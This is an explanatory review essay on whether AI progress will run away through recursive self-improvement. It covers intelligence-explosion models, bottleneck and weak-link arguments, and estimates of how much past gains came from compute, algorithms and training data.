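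Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from tokens. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. So:

workforce = tokens per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day = 10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

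That is 20 million researchers, at a company that employs a few thousand at most. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million, which allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

This calculation estimates how many working days' worth of text the chips could produce, not how much good research the company would get. It assumes that the company uses all of its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers, and that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI this capable might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, although the cost would then fall as software improved.

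Research depends on the quality of researchers as well as their number, and if Tadepalli is right, a million mediocre AI copies might achieve little. Chan and colleagues accept this but argue that if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, making AI more capable could speed up research by more than simple models predict, because those models only count copies.

They also suggest imagining the reverse, in which AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked a tenth as fast. Progress would probably slow dramatically, which makes it plausible that a much larger workforce would speed it up. But the speedup may not be as large as the slowdown, since extra researchers may duplicate each other's work and would have to share the same chips for experiments.

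### Why full automation might not be enough

An intelligence explosion isn't guaranteed even if AI does all of the research, contrary to Good's "unquestionably." Eth and Davidson show why with a toy model. A company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether the next doubling takes less time depends on how many papers it requires.

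| Doubling | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In both cases AI does all of the work, the workforce doubles each time, and ideas get harder to find. In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, so it takes longer even with twice the workforce. In the explosion, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, so it takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 2 months, the toy model goes through infinitely many doublings in 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, though real software would reach some physical limit first. The break-even point is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

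So the argument depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Good didn't discuss. Researchers have tried to estimate this rate from past progress, and their estimates are uncertain enough to fall on both sides of the break-even point.

Even a fizzle, in which progress keeps slowing, could bring large gains quickly. Suppose full automation cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one, and each later doubling took 35% longer than the last. The first five doublings would take about 300 days, making software about 30 times better within a year. This also casts doubt on Yudkowsky's view that the process must either stall or take off, because a loop close to the break-even point could produce years of fast but fairly ordinary progress.

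Besides the number of papers, Chan and colleagues list three possible obstacles: a shortage of compute or data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take a fixed amount of time, such as training runs of three months or longer. Eth and Davidson think training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If software became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could make its training runs a third as long and still put 10 times as much effective compute into each. Chan and colleagues are less sure how far this can go, and they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, which is a much weaker claim than Good's.

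### How large and how fast

The most detailed estimate is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They imagine AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much thinking, but in their simple model of research it speeds up software progress by much less:

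30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

The first factor, having 30 times as many researchers, has a small effect because they duplicate each other's work and have no more compute for experiments than before. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't add to the duplication, but the shortage of experimental compute still limits it. Surveys of researchers gave Davidson and Houlden estimates of a 10- to 28-fold speed-up, but they chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

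They then guessed how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take 10²⁸ calculations. A person's learning over a lifetime takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴, which suggests that training could become 10,000 times as efficient just by matching the brain. They thought software could become much more efficient than the brain, because the brain sees little data for its size and spends much of its time on things unrelated to AI research. They allowed for a total improvement of between 10⁶-fold and 10¹⁶-fold.

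This is the shakiest part of the estimate, and they say it involves a lot of guesswork. The largest gain in training efficiency they found in historical data was about 100-fold over three years. Even the bottom of their range is 10,000 times larger than that.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values for these quantities. They measured the results in years of progress at recent rates, counting the gains from both compute and software.

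| Amount of progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3. Davidson and Houlden call their view intermediate. Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion might last years or only seconds. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that one would improve algorithms by more than about tenfold.

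Much of the 60% doesn't depend on runaway acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress. If automation made software progress 8 times as fast and the pace then held steady, one year would bring eight years of software progress, which is worth four years of progress overall, so the initial jump would be enough by itself. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one year is much harder, because software would have to improve about 10 billion-fold without research slowing down much. In their median case, progress accelerates at first but starts to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

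The model also leaves out some things that could slow progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They also start at full automation, by which time less capable AI may already have found the easiest improvements. When they modelled gradual automation of research instead, the chance of making three years' progress in one year barely changed, and the chance of making ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30%. However, that version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve. They have little confidence in the specific numbers.

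### A prediction more than an explanation

Supporters of this account mostly don't claim that self-improvement produced the gains so far. Chan and colleagues describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady, and say an intelligence explosion would depart from that trend. In September 2026 they thought, as did Cunningham and colleagues, that AI still contributed too little to research to set one off, though newer systems were probably getting close. Chan and colleagues expected AI to automate most AI research within a few years.

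In March 2025, Eth and Davidson wrote that AI was helping AI researchers by summarising papers, completing lines of code and generating training data. By then, AI had advanced from GPT-2 to models that could hold a conversation, write software and answer PhD-level science questions. People had done most of the research behind those gains, so self-improvement can't explain much of the progress before 2025. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, and self-improvement could explain more of the progress since 2025.

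Efficiency pressure could explain most past progress even if self-improvement explains most future progress. This makes the self-improvement account hard to test on historical data, because its supporters expect a steady trend while people still do most of the research. They predict that the trend will break as AI takes over more of the work.

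## The case that AI speeds up its own development without a runaway

Some researchers accept that AI will do more and more of the work of building AI, and that this will speed up progress. But they don't expect progress to run away, because they think too much of each gain is lost before it contributes to the next.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), gave this view a name. Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, lists three conditions for a runaway:

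1. The loop is closed, so models can keep improving themselves and producing better models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so each new model brings larger improvements than the last one did.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency to friction.

Lambert also describes three kinds of friction. He doesn't pair them with the conditions, but they match fairly well.

AI may not be able to keep improving itself without people, because it can automate only a narrow part of the research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but users don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. The best researchers weigh many measures at once and get many ideas to work together. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model useful to people, lies in the last 1–3% of performance.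 He also remembers the excitement during his PhD about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the design of models, but it never changed his job.

The loop may not amplify itself because extra agents add less and less. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and someone has to find work for them. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

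speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, and N is the number of agents. If p is 90%, 10 agents make the work about 5 times as fast, and 10,000 agents make it almost 10 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make it fully 10 times as fast, because the other 10% of the work still takes as long as before.

The third kind of friction is that people decide who gets money and chips. Lambert doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems to run experiments from start to finish, though he considers this a smaller obstacle than the others. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but he still thinks AI could become able to replace most remote workers.

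Lambert's argument depends on p staying well below 100%. If AI learns to choose and coordinate tasks, and not just carry them out, p rises, and at 99% the ceiling is 100-fold. Lambert replies that AI managers will run out of useful tasks too. But he also expects the intuition of a few top researchers to remain the final bottleneck, and there is some evidence against that. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

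### The objections of Thorstad and Chollet

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim relies on assumptions about growth that nobody has properly supported. Good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and computers will run into physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also often brought only steady gains in performance, for instance at chess. He thinks supporters of such an ambitious claim need to provide especially good evidence.

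Thorstad finds that evidence missing from the two best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers (2010) and Nick Bostrom (2014). Chalmers assumed that a more intelligent system is at least proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does all the work, so that optimisation power doubles whenever its intelligence does. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also doubles each time, intelligence rises by a fixed amount each year. As with Good's argument, the outcome depends on how fast the problems get harder.

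In Eth and Davidson's toy model, an explosion can happen even as problems get harder, so Thorstad's general point that ideas get harder to find can't settle the question. His objection is a better reason to ask for measurements, and to doubt predictions of orders-of-magnitude gains, than to doubt a shorter burst of acceleration.

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. One of his arguments, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes, is that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. This argument is weak because nobody expects one person to do it alone. AI companies employ thousands of people who build on one another's work, and Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models now generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an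 optimisation problem.

Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary, which describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. In this view, a better brain might achieve little because the environment limits us. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human brains work far better than those of other primates in a huge range of environments. They even work on the Moon, which evolution never prepared us for. An AI would only need to be general in this limited sense.

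Chollet's best argument is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says these bottlenecks typically keep it from leading to an explosion. His main example is science. Discoveries give scientists better tools, and there are far more scientists than there used to be, yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear.

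Science, like chip design, shows that a field can keep improving its own tools for a long time without a runaway. It may still be a poor guide to AI, since a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists the way better AI software produces more AI researchers. Economists have since described more precisely how bottlenecks could stop a self-improvement loop that is already working.

### Low apples and high apples

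Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples. Each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach the whole tree but pick slowly, while a robot (an AI agent) picks quickly but can reach only the low apples:

apples remaining = λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and h and a measure how much picking people and robots have done, respectively, adjusted for how fast each finds apples. The first term is the low apples left, and the second is the high ones, which only people can pick.

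Suppose the robot can reach 60% of the apples, and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. That leaves 30% of the original apples low on the tree and 20% high up. The robot can quickly pick nearly all of the low ones, but it will never reach the high ones. A second robot would add almost nothing, because it can't reach them either. So one agent might do as much as a person does in a week, while two agents do much less than two people.

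In most models of self-improvement, better AI makes research permanently faster. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each new generation of agents causes a jump in progress, which then returns to its old pace until a more capable generation arrives. The results differ because most models reduce everything researchers know to a single number, which treats a hundred small adjustments as equivalent to one deep idea, whereas Cunningham and Shetty track which improvements are left to find as well as how many.

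Some support for this case comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, and four recent ones had help from AI. Two of the AI contributions were routine code changes that saved about 1% each. By contrast, Muon, a training method that people developed through original research, saved 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

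This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because Muon dates from October 2024, when the run still took half an hour and there was more time to save. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes himself but didn't consider them ground-breaking. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could add between a week and a month of expert work to such a problem before they got stuck. Agents have improved since then, so in this model they can reach more of the tree.

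The apple-picking model doesn't rule out a runaway. When agents work on AI itself, the robot eats the apples and gets taller, which lets it reach new ones. If those make it grow by more than last time, growth speeds up without help from people, and if they make it grow by less, growth dies down. The outcome depends on how many apples are just above the robot's current reach, and nobody knows this for AI research. A dense patch could also start a runaway that ends where the apples thin out.

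The model also leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers and any new work that people's discoveries create for agents. Both would make progress faster than the model predicts. It doesn't include the compute that researchers need for experiments either, and a shortage of compute would slow progress.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Suppose training requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If the costs add, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process, A₁ and A₂, like this:

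1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Say each process costs $50 million at first, and AI keeps making the second one cheaper.

| Cost of the process AI can't improve | Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $100 million | 1 |
| $50 million | $25 million | $75 million | 1.33 |
| $50 million | $5 million | $55 million | 1.82 |
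| $50 million | $0.5 million | $50.5 million | 1.98 |
| $50 million | $0 | $50 million | 2 |

If one process accounts for half the cost of training, making it ten times cheaper almost doubles overall efficiency. Making it ten times cheaper again adds only 9%, and even eliminating its cost would only double training's original efficiency. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to cost instead of time. If the process that AI improves had started at 90% of the total cost, the limit would be tenfold.

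The feedback loop weakens as the second process becomes a smaller share of the total cost. At first, making that process 1% more efficient makes training as a whole about 0.5% more efficient. Once it costs only $5 million out of $55 million, the same improvement makes training only about 0.09% more efficient. A loop that was strong enough to sustain itself at the start can therefore become too weak to do so, even though AI is still just as good at the work. Someone looking at the first year's data would see real acceleration and might wrongly expect it to continue.

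The stall ends if AI learns to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where ideas are easy to test. A company can measure within minutes whether new code runs a model faster, but it may need a large training run to find out whether a new model design is better. If the ability gained in one spurt is enough to overcome the next bottleneck, a series of spurts could look much like continuous acceleration.

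### Getting better only at what a computer can check

The loop could also run away in a narrow sense, where AI's ability to improve algorithms accelerates but its broader capabilities do not. The loop depends on AI being good at improving AI, not at running a hospital or judging which scientific questions matter. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine how much AI contributes to the economy.

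Suppose software progress speeds up from 3-fold a year to 9-fold, which is twice as many doublings a year. If each doubling adds only half as much to broad ability as it used to, broad ability improves no faster than before. This could happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. There might then be breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields progressed slowly.

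Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap of this kind. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, and AI has improved rapidly at these. Their own project, CRUX, sets longer and messier tasks. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, describes a July 2026 CRUX study that tested whether agents could do AI research without a fixed target. The agents produced papers, but expert reviewers rejected them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is sensible because a single result goes out of date quickly.

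The CRUX result is also evidence about the loop. If improving AI requires open-ended research, agents that can't do it will leave a bottleneck in the loop, and even narrow acceleration will stall. But if AI companies can get far enough by optimising things they can measure, the loop may not need open-ended research for some time. Narrow progress could also lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI looking for higher benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from much less data, which would help with almost everything.

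### Fast progress in AI and slow change in society

The arguments so far are about whether AI capability could run away, which is a separate question from whether AI would quickly transform society. Lambert doubts that there will be a runaway but expects socially destabilising changes within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

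Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. A company with ten times as many promising drugs would still have to test them. Kapoor and colleagues want research into making trials faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulations. They also criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake. They claim that removing these bottlenecks takes deliberate work and won't happen automatically as AI becomes more capable.

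In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about economic growth. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as computers had in the 1970s, he points out, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer can do calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth doing. Jones calls such tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

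Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into a model in which every task is essential. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose some tasks make up a share s of the economy, and machines start doing an unlimited amount of them for free. If nothing else changes, the size of the economy is multiplied by:

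(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% larger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an example from Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. In the formula above, a 19% gain corresponds to a σ of 0.2, whereas with σ at 0.5, GDP would double. The conclusion that growth will be modest therefore depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure, particularly for an economy with much more capable AI.

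The same reasoning applies to AI research, because Jones and Tonetti assume that producing ideas has weak links too. If AI did unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for 90% of research costs, the formula would give a speed-up of tenfold with σ at 0.5 and less than twofold with σ at 0.2. But an AI company has fewer kinds of weak link than a whole economy, because its research involves almost no physical work. AI could therefore automate the last weak links in AI research long before it automates those in the whole economy.

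Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In their simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last tasks that people do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Both accept that weak links slow growth, but they disagree mainly about how long the links will last.

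Slow change in society can also slow AI development. AI companies need revenue and investment to buy more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues note that even small obstacles to selling AI would reduce what companies can spend on larger training runs. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Weak links delay AI's benefits but don't protect society from its harms in the same way, because, as Jones points out, breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might do little for economic growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Faster progress in one narrow area could therefore be dangerous well before it made most people richer.

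## What produced the gains so far: computing power, data and algorithms

Past progress came from some mix of more computing power, better data and better algorithms. How much each contributed matters to both explanations. For example, a long series of clever ways to use fewer resources would be good evidence for efficiency pressure, and stronger evidence than gains that came mainly from buying more chips.

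Nobody can observe software progress directly, so researchers estimate how much training compute each model took and how capable it is, work out how much of the improvement the extra compute should have produced, and credit the rest to software. This residual includes the effects of better algorithms and data, but also any errors in the estimates of compute or capability.

### Fitting an equation to past models

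Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on how well they predicted the words in a few standard collections of text. A model's average error on this task is its loss, so a lower loss means a better model. Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow:

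loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then treated N and D as if they grew by a fixed percentage each year, so a model from 2023 counts as larger than a 2012 model with the same number of parameters. The percentages that best fitted the data gave the rate of software progress.

By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, efficiency rose 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Physical compute accounted for about 58% of the doublings in effective compute, and efficiency for the rest. When the researchers instead calculated how much each factor had reduced the models' loss, scaling up accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and better algorithms for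 5–40%.

The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. The data contain no gain even half as large, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a model with nearly as much compute as was used in 2023.

The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper, by a different team that Ho also led, replaced loss with the capability score behind the ECI:

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k sets how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that one company had trained with the same methods and data. They had enough data for only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

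e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so software must have produced more of the progress. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the estimates range from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

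Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 7 months, or 1.7 times a year. Comparing models within two families, they found that each doubling of training compute gave about 0.45 doublings of time horizon. Effective compute must therefore have doubled about 3.8 times a year. Physical compute doubled about twice a year, which leaves about 1.8 doublings a year for software, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year.

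### Drawing lines through equally capable models

A simpler method is to pick a level of ability and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025, using an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

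The median line implied a 16-fold gain each year. An average weighted toward the score levels Scher trusted most gave about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold.

The estimates varied widely, with one line implying a 2-fold yearly gain and another 30,000-fold. The steepest line began with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute, not because software had improved that much in a week. Even without Grok 3, the line would imply an implausible 3,000-fold gain. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, said the wide spread showed that the method was unreliable, but he agreed that 3-fold was too low for what Scher was measuring.

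Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly other developers can match something a leading model has already done. Progress at the frontier, where developers have no leading model to learn from, may be slower.

### How fast software has improved

In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed these estimates. His best guess was that software was improving about 10-fold a year, including improvements in post-training, though he indicated that the number was rough.

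| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation fitted to loss, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, later recalculated with newer data) |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines through equally capable models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Equation fitted to benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (95% intervals across three model families) |
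| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Equation fitted to time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95% interval) |
| Ho, February 2026 | Judgement based on all of these | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the others also include some gains from post-training. The ranges are also wide because companies rarely say how much compute they used, so every estimate relies on few models.

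The equations can be wrong too. The 2024 equation assumes every lab has equally good software at any given date. Ho says this is clearly false, and reports Parker Whitfill's argument that progress could have been up to nine times slower than estimated.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much compute to train as its GPT-3 (2020), but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies a 2- to 5-fold gain in training efficiency each year.

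Higher rates are harder to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if software efficiency grew 10-fold a year, V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet both are transformers, the design behind nearly all modern language models. V3 has a mixture of experts and some other improvements, but it's hard to see how these could produce a million-fold gain.

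### Testing the algorithms directly

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the missing gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more training compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters during training, and the method for keeping track of word order.

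Most of these improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from using a transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

The researchers then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, still 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate.

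The explanation they propose is that some innovations are scale-dependent, so small experiments miss most of their benefit. To test this, they compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. The researchers trained both designs at many sizes and fitted these curves:

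transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as training compute, C, grows. No model can get below a loss of 1.9 on this text, and the excess over 1.9 shrinks in proportion to C^-0.093 for the transformer and C^-0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 10^0.39, or 2.4.

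In the first version of the paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A later revision changed these figures to 7.9 and 29. The transformer's design was the same at both points, and only the amount of compute differed.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended increasing model size much faster than training data. By their formulas, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that both should grow about equally, which in this example means tenfold each. The mistake wasted little compute in small training runs but more in larger ones.

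Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the scale of a major 2023 training run, about 10²² operations. Each share in this table is a share of doublings.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
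| All of these | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the explained gain. The explained total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the gap may reflect better data, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from a few old ones whose benefits kept growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the paper's first version to estimate how much software efficiency would have improved without larger training runs. With the actual growth in compute, software became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, or about half as many doublings. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the switch to transformers.

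Scale dependence also means that the rate of software progress depends on the baseline used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

The extrapolation is the study's main weakness. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers had to extend the curves at least 100,000-fold to reach the scale of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Another way of extending the curves gives a range of 17-fold to about 2 million-fold. LSTMs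 might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years learning how to train large ones, as they did with transformers.

The sizes of the gains are therefore very uncertain. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale within the experiments, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the explained gain in all of these variations. Their share could even be higher, since Forethought cites two studies in which mixtures of experts also helped more in larger runs, with gains of 7-fold and 20-fold instead of 2-fold.

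### The case that most of the progress came from data

Ho thinks better data produced most of the software progress, and he considers Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* the best argument for this. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

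Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child whose parents have drilled them for an exam from an early age will outscore an equally bright child who has never seen one. Llama 2 probably holds more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that.

AI companies' spending also suggests that they value data highly. Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year. Millidge believes most of that revenue came from the big AI labs. The training material includes questions and worked answers by doctors and scientists, and copies of popular websites in which agents can practise.

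Millidge's argument is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results, which measure only how well models predict ordinary web text. Training on a million practice exam questions may greatly improve a model's benchmark scores without making it much better at predicting such text. One of the researchers made the same point in a comment on Millidge's essay, adding that their results don't show what made models more capable in general.

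Millidge suggested testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) did this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They used a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

With 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 data was 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data, while the 2025 design was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 design. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset came from a much larger part of the web and was filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

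Patel and Han describe the gains from data and design as mostly independent, but the two seem to overlap when measured in compute. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the gains were independent, the separate improvements of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold.

Which data is better also depends on the test. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 web pages. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

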